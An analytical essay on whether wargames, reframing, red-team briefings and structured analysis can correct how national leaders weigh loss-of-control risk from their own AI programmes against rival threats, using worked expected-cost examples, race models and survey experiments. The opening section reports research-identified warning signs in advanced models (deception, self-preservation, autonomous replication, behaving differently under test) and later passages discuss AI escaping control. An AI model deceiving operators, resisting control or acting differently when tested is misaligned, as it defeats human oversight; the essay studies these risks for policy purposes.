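# Can wargames, reframing and structured analysis correct how leaders judge catastrophic risk from their own AI programmes?

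## The discounted risk and what it would mean to correct it

A government that builds or sponsors advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs two kinds of risk. The rival threat is the harm a leader expects from another state getting ahead in AI or using AI against the government. Self-generated risk is the risk that the government's own programme ends in catastrophe. Most of the debate about self-generated risk concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for policymakers, adds to this definition that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. No such catastrophe has happened. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, list deception, self-preservation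 and autonomous replication as warning signs researchers have identified in advanced models, and find that governments lack a common framework for analysing the risk.

Some researchers argue that national leaders wrongly weigh the risk from their own AI programmes against the threat from rivals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to dismiss it as science fiction, and think this complacency may lead states to underestimate the danger. They also quote a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Complacent officials have the probability wrong, while those who knowingly gamble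 may have it right but dread defeat more. From here on, "the discount" means giving the risk from one's own AI programme less weight, relative to the threat from rivals, than the evidence warrants. This covers complacent officials, but it covers the gamblers only if their dread of defeat is itself out of proportion.

The error could arise because a rival has a name, a budget and a history of hostile acts, while an accident at home is only a probability, and it involves machines that the leader's own engineers built. The best-known general account is *Hawkish Biases*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon (2009). It argues that nearly all the biases psychologists had recently uncovered make a hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be. Two of those biases bear directly on a home programme. People exaggerate how far outcomes depend on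 their own actions (the illusion of control), and they expect better results for themselves than for others. In one study, founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, when about a third of such businesses succeed. McDermott (2026), writing on nuclear deterrence, adds several more, including the planning fallacy, which is undue optimism about how a project will go, and the prominence effect, in which people base a choice on the consideration that seems most important when they should have weighed several.

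None of this shows that any leader has discounted AI risk. The experiments that Kahneman and Renshon cite for these biases did not involve conflict, let alone AI. *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (Opinio Juris, 2007) reports the journalist Matthew Continetti's objection that doves exhibit the biases just as often as hawks. Kahneman and Renshon concede that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in a given decision. Where no objective criterion exists, they treat the opinion of a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer as the unbiased judgment. That standard helps little with loss of control, because expert opinion on its likelihood varies greatly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

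*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to a 2024 essay that urged the United States to stay ahead of China, draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that when states treat a threat to humanity as a matter of national security, they tend to fail to contain it and often make it worse. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall points out that when nuclear weapons were invented, people also disagreed over whether they posed an existential threat.

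### A worked example

Suppose a leader must choose between racing (developing AI as fast as possible) and pacing (slowing down to leave time for safety work). The figures that follow are invented. Loss of control does 100 units of harm, a rival's win does 40, and any other outcome does none. The two bad outcomes cannot both happen.

| | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss of control | 10% | 4% |
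| Chance that the rival gets there first | 20% | 30% |
| Expected cost | 18 | 16 |
| Expected cost if the leader halves both loss-of-control figures | 13 | 14 |

The expected loss from racing is 10% of 100 plus 20% of 40, or 10 + 8 = 18. For pacing it is 4 + 12 = 16, so pacing is the better choice. A leader who halves both loss-of-control figures calculates 5 + 8 = 13 for racing and 2 + 12 = 14 for pacing, and so chooses to race. The discount reverses the choice even though the leader reasons correctly from the discounted figures.

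Overestimating the rival threat has the same effect. If the original loss-of-control figures stay the same but the leader believes that pacing gives the rival a 40% chance of winning instead of 30%, the expected loss from pacing appears to be 20, compared with 18 from racing. The illusion of control would encourage this mistake, because it leads a leader to overrate how much the home programme's speed decides the outcome. An exercise that focuses only on runaway AI would not correct it.

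Researchers dispute whether a leader who gives loss of control little weight is making an error, since this may be a rational response to a rival who is racing anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a catastrophe strikes both sides, whoever causes it, and finds that the harm from it cancels out of each racer's decision. In the worked example, this would mean that pacing leaves the chance of loss of control at 10%. The loss is then 22 from pacing and 18 from racing, and the gap of 4 stays the same if the 10% becomes 5% or 50%. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a different result by modelling two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Only racing can last when the risk of disaster is low, either racing or pacing can last when it is intermediate,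 and only pacing can last when it is high. They think the result might extend to the United States and China. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, and replies that it describes the moment before a race begins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the problem of imposing a shared hazard on others from the problem created by the contest itself, and neither requires anyone to misjudge a probability. The difference between the models that matters here is whether restraint at home makes the catastrophe less likely. Unless it does, correcting a rational leader's estimate of the risk will not change the decision to race.

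### Persuasion and debiasing

Now suppose that the halved figures are the true ones. A leader who believes them is right to race, at an expected loss of 13. Then an exercise with a frightening scenario doubles the leader's estimates to 10% and 4%, and the leader switches to pacing, which has an expected loss of 14 on the true figures. The organisers could observe only a shaken participant, a higher estimate and a more cautious policy, all of which would look like success even though the exercise had caused an error.

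Persuasion and debiasing therefore need separate names. Persuasion moves people towards the persuader's view, while debiasing moves their judgments closer to what the evidence supports. For some leaders, debiasing would mean lowering their estimate of the risk of losing control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats both overreaction and inaction as dangers, and recommends that policymakers read its assessment as a baseline for monitoring, not a ceiling on the risk.

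The two errors need not be equally bad. In the example, racing when the higher figures are true wastes 2 units, and pacing when the lower figures are true wastes 1. A leader who cannot tell which set is right should race only if the chance that the higher figures are true is below one in three. A leader can accept this reason for caution without first being frightened into a higher estimate.

The natural way to tell debiasing from mere persuasion is to test calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" on a thousand days is well calibrated if it rains on about a hundred of them. There is no such series of forecasts and outcomes for loss of control. If one adviser puts the risk at 10% and another at 5%, and the programme ends without an accident, the first had given that outcome a probability of 90% and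 the second 95%, so the result barely favours the second. An accident would favour the first by two to one, which is still weak evidence, and it would come too late to use.

Researchers must therefore use substitutes, one of which is coherence between related estimates. Kahneman and Renshon note that wars generally occur when the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. At least one side must then be wrong, and an observer can know this before the war starts. The same check works on a single adviser. Someone who puts loss of control within five years at 8% and loss of control within ten years at 6% has made a mistake, whatever the truth about AI. But passing the check shows little, since both sets of figures in the worked example pass it.

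The best available data do not yet show that accuracy on short-range forecasts indicates whose estimate of catastrophe to trust, although it looks like a more promising test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with records of unusually accurate prediction) for a tournament on threats to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and participants' accuracy on those 38 did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. Both groups had also underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, while domain experts had given 8.6%. Short-range scores can therefore help identify advisers who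 misjudge how fast AI is progressing.

A third substitute is to check whether people respond to evidence in both directions. Someone who reasons well should grow more worried on learning that a model deceived its testers, and less worried on learning that the safeguards held against a determined attack. Probability theory requires a person's present estimate to equal the average of the estimates they might hold after a test, weighted by how likely each result is. If a leader at 10% thinks an alarming result and a reassuring one are equally likely, and the alarming one would raise the estimate to 14%, the reassuring one must lower it to 6%. If the AI always escapes in an exercise, players who leave with higher estimates have shown only that they respond to alarming scenarios. To learn more, the organisers would need to run a version in which the system stays under control. Even then the evidence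 may be hard to interpret, since, as Somani and colleagues warn, models may behave differently under test than in use.

### Four proposed remedies

*Wargames and scenario exercises.* In a wargame, people play decision-makers whose choices affect how a scenario unfolds. A tabletop exercise is a shorter, discussion-based form in which players respond to a prepared scenario. In the Day After AGI exercises run by RAND, a US research organisation, players take the roles of the National Security Council's principals, debate courses of action and recommend one to the president. The organisers then publish an after-action report describing what players did and said. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of another, an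 AI-generated virus, with 119 officials, analysts and subject-matter experts taking part in total.

Reframing means describing the same facts differently, in this case presenting loss of control as a form of defeat. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence is attractive only if it would give its owner a decisive advantage over the militaries of other great powers, and that a system that strong would also do the most damage if it escaped control. It would probably also have to act autonomously, which makes escape more likely.

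A red team is a group told to attack something to expose its faults. An AI red team tries to get a model to deceive its operators or break out of its restrictions. In a *red-team briefing*, the team tells officials what it found.

*Structured analytic techniques* are written procedures that intelligence services use to make analysts set out and test their reasoning. In one of them, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list several explanations and mark which evidence contradicts each. They then reject the explanations that fit the evidence worst, instead of collecting support for a favourite.

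"Red team" also refers to an analytic technique. In intelligence work, the group often attacks an assessment rather than an AI model. For example, a red team assigned to a government paper on the AI race might take up the case made by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues cite. He concludes that American actors, almost entirely by themselves, constructed and promoted the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. The red team would argue this as strongly as it could and see whether the paper's conclusions held up. Testers who attack a model bring officials new facts, though they may mislead them by reporting only the attacks that worked. This second kind of red team may add no new facts, but it shows whether the conclusion follows from the existing ones.

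### The outcome ladder

An intervention may change four things, listed here from least to most important. The first is a reaction, as when an official leaves a tabletop exercise and calls it the most useful afternoon of the year. The second is an estimate, as when the same official moves from 5% to 8% on a questionnaire about loss of control. The third is a recommendation, and the fourth is a decision, as when a president holds back money for a training run until outside testers have examined the model. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides evidence about recommendations. It describes six runs of a scenario in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within twelve months. Players who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to falling behind China favoured countering Chinese progress or speeding up American work. Players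 who stressed safety favoured an understanding with China, even if that reduced the American lead somewhat. These results link what players believed to what they advised, but they don't show whether the exercise changed either.

A change on one rung of the ladder need not lead to a change on the next. An official may raise their estimate of the risk and still advise racing, for the reasons Tan gives. A minister may slow a programme for fear of embarrassment without changing their estimate. The available kinds of evidence differ in how far up the ladder they reach.

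| Kind of evidence | Rungs it can inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | None directly; it shows when a better estimate ought to change a choice | Whether leaders reason that way |
| Survey experiments | Reaction and estimate, among the public | Whether officials respond alike |
| Experiments on officials | Estimate and recommendation | Whether the effect survives in office |
| Tests of techniques | Estimate, including its accuracy | Whether gains carry over to questions without known answers |
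| Before-and-after measurements | Estimate | Whether the exercise caused the change, and how long it lasts |
| Game records | Reaction, and recommendation inside the game | What players would have advised without the game |
| Historical cases | Decision | Which of several causes produced it |
| Recent AI policy | Decision | The cause, and usually whether the decision was right |

Accuracy is easiest to judge in experiments where nobody is making a real decision, because researchers testing an analytic technique can choose problems whose answers they already know and count the errors. Historical cases contain real decisions and, eventually, real outcomes, but historians who know the outcome are prone to what Kahneman and Renshon call hindsight bias, which makes it too easy to find flaws in decisions whose makers can no longer defend themselves.

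## The argument that losing control of AI is losing the race

Reframing is the only one of the four remedies that consists of an argument. Organisers can run a wargame or briefing well or badly, but whether an argument is sound does not depend on who presents it. It therefore makes sense to check the reasoning before asking whether leaders find it persuasive.

### Who makes the argument

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, made this argument in Time in May 2023. She wrote that one side in a classic arms race can, at least in theory, get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint and that it would be better to sprint first,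 since he can do it more carefully than Bob. Grace says that whether rushing is the losing move depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one party's safety work protects the others, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger grows when more parties speed up, and how the others respond.

The physicist Max Tegmark calls the contest between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) a "suicide race". He criticises the claim that the United States must build AGI because China otherwise will. He has yet to hear a version of it that makes sense to someone who expects the race to end with nobody in control, and he finds that people who make it usually also dismiss the risk of extinction.

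In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the rapid progress needed to make the AI race worth winning would also make loss of control more likely. They start from the premise of those who favour racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, AI would have to improve very fast around the point of superintelligence, because rivals could match a gradual gain or attack the project before it succeeded. But control is hardest when AI improves fast, because methods that work on one generation of systems may fail on the next, and developers would have little time to invent new ones.

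Katzke and Futerman argue that the more decisive a leader expects superintelligence to be, the more likely that leader should think loss of control is, but they take no position on how likely it is. Their argument can help with debiasing in a way that a slogan can't, because it gives observers a way to check a leader's reasoning. If they are right, a leader who becomes convinced that superintelligence would be decisive, but doesn't change their estimate of loss of control, has made a mistake that an observer can spot without knowing the true probability. Likewise, a leader who comes to doubt that any AI would be decisive should worry less about losing to a rival and somewhat less about losing control.

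In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state too, and that the drive for a monopoly might end in victory for the AIs themselves. Yet they do not recommend a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger one, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Instead, they expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The idea that everyone loses if AI escapes control can therefore support attacking a rival's programme as well as slowing one's own.

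### What the word "defeat" changes

The invented figures from the opening section show how much work the reframing can do. Racing brought a 10% chance of loss of control and a 20% chance that the rival gets there first. Pacing brought 4% and 30%. Count a rival's win as one defeat, and let *k* stand for how many times worse loss of control is. The expected cost, in defeats, is then

- racing: 0.10*k* + 0.20
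- pacing: 0.04*k* + 0.30

Pacing is better when 0.04*k* + 0.30 is less than 0.10*k* + 0.20, which means *k* must exceed 0.10/0.06, or about 1.67. The numerator is how much pacing raises the chance that the rival is first, and the denominator is how much it lowers the chance of losing control.

| How the leader counts loss of control | *k* | Racing | Pacing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Racing |
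| As a defeat like any other | 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | Racing |
| At the break-even ratio | 1.67 | 0.37 | 0.37 | Neither |
| As in the opening section (100 units against 40) | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Pacing |

Calling loss of control a defeat moves the leader from the first row to the second. Racing's advantage shrinks from 10 points to 4, but the leader still races. The reframing would change that choice only where the ratio is below one, meaning that pacing lowers the chance of losing control by more than it raises the chance of a rival victory. If pacing raised the rival's chance to 25% instead of 30%, the ratio would be 0.83, and a leader who considered the two outcomes equally bad would slow down.

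Discounting both loss-of-control figures by half doubles the ratio to 3.33. A *k* of 2.5 no longer exceeds it, so the choice reverses.

*The Manhattan Trap* also contains a case in which a state accepts that losing control is losing, but races anyway. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance of China building it. China would then either lose control or dominate, and the United States regards those two outcomes as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state which puts its own survival first would build, because 10% is less than 20%.

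So a leader who accepts the reframing needs other beliefs to favour pacing. The leader must believe that going slower at home makes loss of control less likely. Otherwise the denominator is zero and no value of *k* is high enough. This belief is false in Tan's model, where the shared catastrophe cancels out of each racer's decision. The leader must also believe that pacing does not give the rival too large an advantage, which depends largely on whether the rival slows down as well. Finally, unless the ratio is below one, the leader must regard loss of control as worse than defeat by a factor greater than the ratio.

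### A model of when a moratorium pays

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad loss of control must be before a self-interested state would stop developing superintelligence. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competition leads developers to skimp on safety. The main change is that the harm from a catastrophe can now exceed the benefit of winning the race.

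Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. If both do the same, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. With no lead, each side has a 50% chance. A state that races while the other pauses gains speed, and the size of the gain depends on how much safety it gives up. The winner's choice then settles whether a catastrophe follows. A winner that paused never causes one, and a winner that raced causes one 15% of the time, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both sides *C*.

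For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas give these chances:

| | State A wins safely | State B wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A races, B pauses | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| A pauses, B races | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

Suppose state B pauses. If state A also pauses instead of racing, B's chance of winning rises by 31.8 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe falls by 12.3. A therefore joins the pause only if catastrophe is at least 2.59 times as bad as defeat (31.8 divided by 12.3), with both measured from a safe win. The paper's *C* measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 more than a defeat, so the threshold is *C* = 1.59. A state that considers catastrophe only as bad as defeat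 has *C* = 0, so it races.

If B is racing, A gains far less from restraint. Pausing alone cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3% and raises B's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 69.5%. Catastrophe would have to be nearly ten times as bad as defeat (*C* = 8.86) before A would choose to pause.

These two thresholds separate three of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. Below the lower threshold, both states race (Preemption). Above the higher one, both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). In between, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race (Trust). The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead of the other. The frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

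The reframing is enough on its own only for a frontrunner with a large lead. A frontrunner that would win at least 81% of the time at equal effort gains so little from extra speed that it will join a pausing rival even if it considers catastrophe no worse than defeat. The laggard facing it would need to consider catastrophe about four times as bad as defeat to do the same. The argument may therefore convince the leading country but not the one behind it, and if the laggard races, the frontrunner also needs a stronger reason to pause.

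Several of the model's assumptions favour a moratorium. Under a pause, one of the two states still wins, only later and always safely, and there is no outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence. The game ends with the first success, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing state might go on to build its own system. They also leave beliefs, including the discounting of risk, for future work. A state that correctly judges the speed it gains by racing but puts the risk at 7.5% instead of 15% would join a pause only if it thought catastrophe at least 5.2 times as bad as defeat, twice the earlier figure. The paper takes open letters, polls and government summits since 2023 as signs that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. But these mostly show how many people worry about AI, whereas *C* measures how bad a leader thinks the catastrophe would be compared with losing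 to a rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use simpler payoffs and run into the same difficulty. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, racing together 2, and holding back alone 0. They first argue that a race multiplies catastrophic risks, and lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1, but a state still does better by racing in every case. They then argue that a lead may not bring domination, since rivals can steal or copy models or sabotage the leader, and lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. A state whose rival holds back now does equally well by racing or holding back, and they conclude that racing no longer dominates.

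That conclusion is a little too strong. With the paper's numbers, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Restraint would be the better response to a racing rival only if racing together were worth less than 0, the value of being the only one to hold back. That would be true if the added risk of extinction were worse than the added risk of domination. The paper raises this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside. It also warns readers to trust only the order of its numbers.

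*The Manhattan Trap* uses illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone, so each state wants restraint as long as the other will join it. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. Imperfect verification would therefore be good enough. But this result depends on the assumption that a state would rather see both sides hold back than win alone, which someone who favours racing would deny.

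### Objections and replies

A leader may think loss of control too improbable to worry about. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is by hypothesis beyond our conception. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People could hardly have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has since become a real risk. This reply removes one reason for a low estimate, but neither it nor the reframing gives a reason for a high one. If the leader in the worked example puts loss of control at 0.1% when racing and 0.04% when pacing, the break-even ratio is 167. To prefer pacing, such a leader would need new evidence about AI systems or would have to regard catastrophe as hundreds of times worse than defeat.

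Some people have come close to the second position. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that when Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. They would like AI policy to stay near that threshold. But calculations put the risk of ignition below it and the test went ahead, so nobody had to give up the bomb for the sake of caution.

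Others accept the risk and conclude that their country should get ahead to manage it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. A related argument is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may need those systems' help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe only while developers' ability to handle AI systems stays ahead of the capabilities of the systems they have built. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use unless someone can halt its development, and a race makes halting harder. A race also shortens the time researchers have to study each generation of systems, by half if development runs twice as fast.

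The example suggests that the choice depends heavily on whether the leader uses its lead for safety work. If extra safety work cuts racing's chance of loss of control from 10% to 6%, pacing avoids only 2 points of risk, and the ratio rises from 1.67 to 5, strongly in favour of racing. But safety work also gives the rival time to catch up. If that raises the rival's chance of winning under racing from 20% to 25%, the ratio falls to 2.5, and the leader who thinks loss of control 2.5 times as bad as defeat has no reason to prefer either course. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the lead would go to safety at all. In their view, the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its makers intended. They also ask why China would wait for the United States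 to finish.

The hardest objection to the reframing is that the rival may lose control anyway. Grace's sprinter on the ice reasons this way. In the worked example, every rival victory left the rival in control of its AI. If half of those victories instead end in loss of control, racing carries a 20% chance of loss of control (10% at home and 10% abroad) and a 10% chance of domination. Pacing carries 19% and 15%. It lowers the chance of loss of control by one point and raises the chance of domination by five, so the ratio is 5. If 60% of rival victories end in loss of control, pacing does not reduce the overall chance of it. Above that figure, pacing makes loss of control more likely, and a leader who cares only about avoiding it should race. The reframing then supports racing, provided that the leader is right about the rival's recklessness. People who expect to be more careful than others,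 as Grace's sprinter does, are likely to overestimate that recklessness.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and it can also use deterrence or offer cooperation. They think deterrence by sabotage has limits, because it could escalate to missile strikes on data centres, and because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without the large data centres that make good targets. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states tell rivals what they learn about keeping AI safe, which would slow nobody down. Each state has a reason to do this, because none wants a rival to lose control. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action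 links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example, this would lower the share of rival victories that end in catastrophe. It would help whether or not the leader chose to race, and if that share had been high, it would also strengthen the case for pacing.

Some leaders regard domination by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The article argues that ignoring the risk is rational because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. That follows only if a state's own restraint would not lower the risk enough to outweigh the greater chance of defeat.

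One reply, which *The Manhattan Trap* quotes from Nathan Sears, is that no nation can survive the end of humanity, so a threat to humanity is a threat to every nation. This is correct, but it shows only that extinction is at least as bad as national destruction, which puts *k* at one. To put *k* higher, a leader must value something that could survive conquest but not extinction, such as the lives of the population or the chance that a later generation regains its freedom. Compton made such a judgment when he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". But loss of control might stop short of extinction, and then even Compton's ranking might not settle whether it is worse than conquest.

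Katzke and Futerman try to avoid the disagreement by questioning how good victory would be. They argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a country that raced to save its democracy might lose it to the handful of people running the project. A leader can accept this argument, and value winning less, without caring more about humanity. Tegmark argues that countries don't have to choose between racing and submitting. Both could keep building powerful AI tools that they can control, and keep relying on nuclear deterrence. In his view, even someone who thinks lasting dictatorship far more likely than extinction should not build a system that nobody knows how to control. His argument assumes that a state can tell in advance which systems it can control, and that its rival will also refrain from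 building the others. Leaders who still disagree after hearing these arguments disagree about values, which debiasing would not resolve.

The last objection is that the reframing reminds leaders they have a rival, because it presents loss of control as a way of losing the race. Rendall and colleagues end by warning that AI could win the race, although they also fear that talk of a race will goad China into one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no true race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many of their leading models. If a state starts racing because it wrongly believes its rival is racing, the rival could start racing in response.

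A defender could answer that leaders think about rivals anyway, and that an argument has to start from what its audience already cares about. The damage done by the reminder then depends on how much it changes the leader's view of defeat. In the worked example, loss of control counted as 100 units of harm and a rival's win as 40. Suppose the reframing convinces a leader to count the 100 in full, but the talk of winning and losing also raises the 40 to 60. Loss of control is then only 1.67 times as bad as a rival's win, and racing and pacing have the same expected harm of 22 units, so the comparison no longer favours slowing down.

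## Survey experiments on how AI risk is framed for the public

A survey experiment can test whether talk of winning and losing makes people more cautious about AI or more afraid of the rival. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference in the answers too large to be chance must come from the messages. Polls and focus groups usually don't use random assignment.

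### An experiment on the arms race with China

The closest test of the reframing is a survey from June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov, having registered their analysis in advance. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures funded the work.

Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A quarter read nothing else, and the rest also read one of three messages. The nationalist message reported calls for the United States to invest much more in AI to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official described China's effort as a "21st Century Manhattan Project". The arms-race message warned that both countries might rush to deploy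 military systems they did not fully understand or could not control, and that this could lead to catastrophic accidents, such as an automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated the passage about accidents word for word, but ended with Stephen Hawking's statements that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and that, if properly managed, it could do good.

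Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some US advantages. The table shows the share of each group that agreed and its average score from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), calculated from the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

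| Message | Agree: invest more | Average | Agree: cooperate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| Arms race | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

Only the arms-race message had a clear effect, and only on support for investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, reports a 27% drop in agreement, but the share agreeing fell by just three percentage points, while the share disagreeing rose from 14% to 20%. The report does not define the 27%. It matches the fall in the average score from 0.61 to 0.45 when "don't know" answers are replaced with the overall average, as the Center's *Appendix A* specifies. This percentage depends on where the scale puts its zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same change would be a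 fall from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5%. The report's summary more accurately says that the message "slightly decreases" support.

Luck could also explain part of it. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect, six independent comparisons would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level. These six share a control group, so they are not fully independent, but the figure is a fair guide to how far to trust one small positive result.

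The passage about uncontrollable systems cannot explain the result by itself, because the common-humanity group read the same passage and its support for investment barely changed. The difference came from either the quotations or chance. Musk blamed the danger on the competition, while Hawking spoke of AI in general and ended hopefully. If the quotations mattered, people drew a conclusion about military spending only when they were told that the race caused the danger.

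Most respondents did not treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other and 0 means no relation. It was still very weak in the arms-race group, at −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. Someone who becomes more willing to cooperate with China may therefore still support a military build-up. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, that explain why investing in military AI makes cooperation less likely.

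Critics of the reframing worried that talk of a race reminds people of their rival. The experiment could not detect this side effect because every group, including the control group, had already read about an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe also did not ask people, after the messages, how likely they thought a loss of control was. They measured which policies people preferred, so a respondent could have moved towards restraint without becoming better informed.

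Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe did ask how likely people thought various global risks were within ten years, each of which could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. The average answer was 45% for harmful consequences of AI and 60% for conflict between major countries, which respondents also expected to do more damage. So the public ranked the danger from other countries above the danger from AI, as the discount would predict. But an average of 45% does not suggest complacency about AI, and a campaign that raised it further might have made people's estimates less accurate.

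### Warnings that people find convincing

More recent studies have mostly looked for warnings about AI that hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want the public to demand stronger policies on AI risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other groups.

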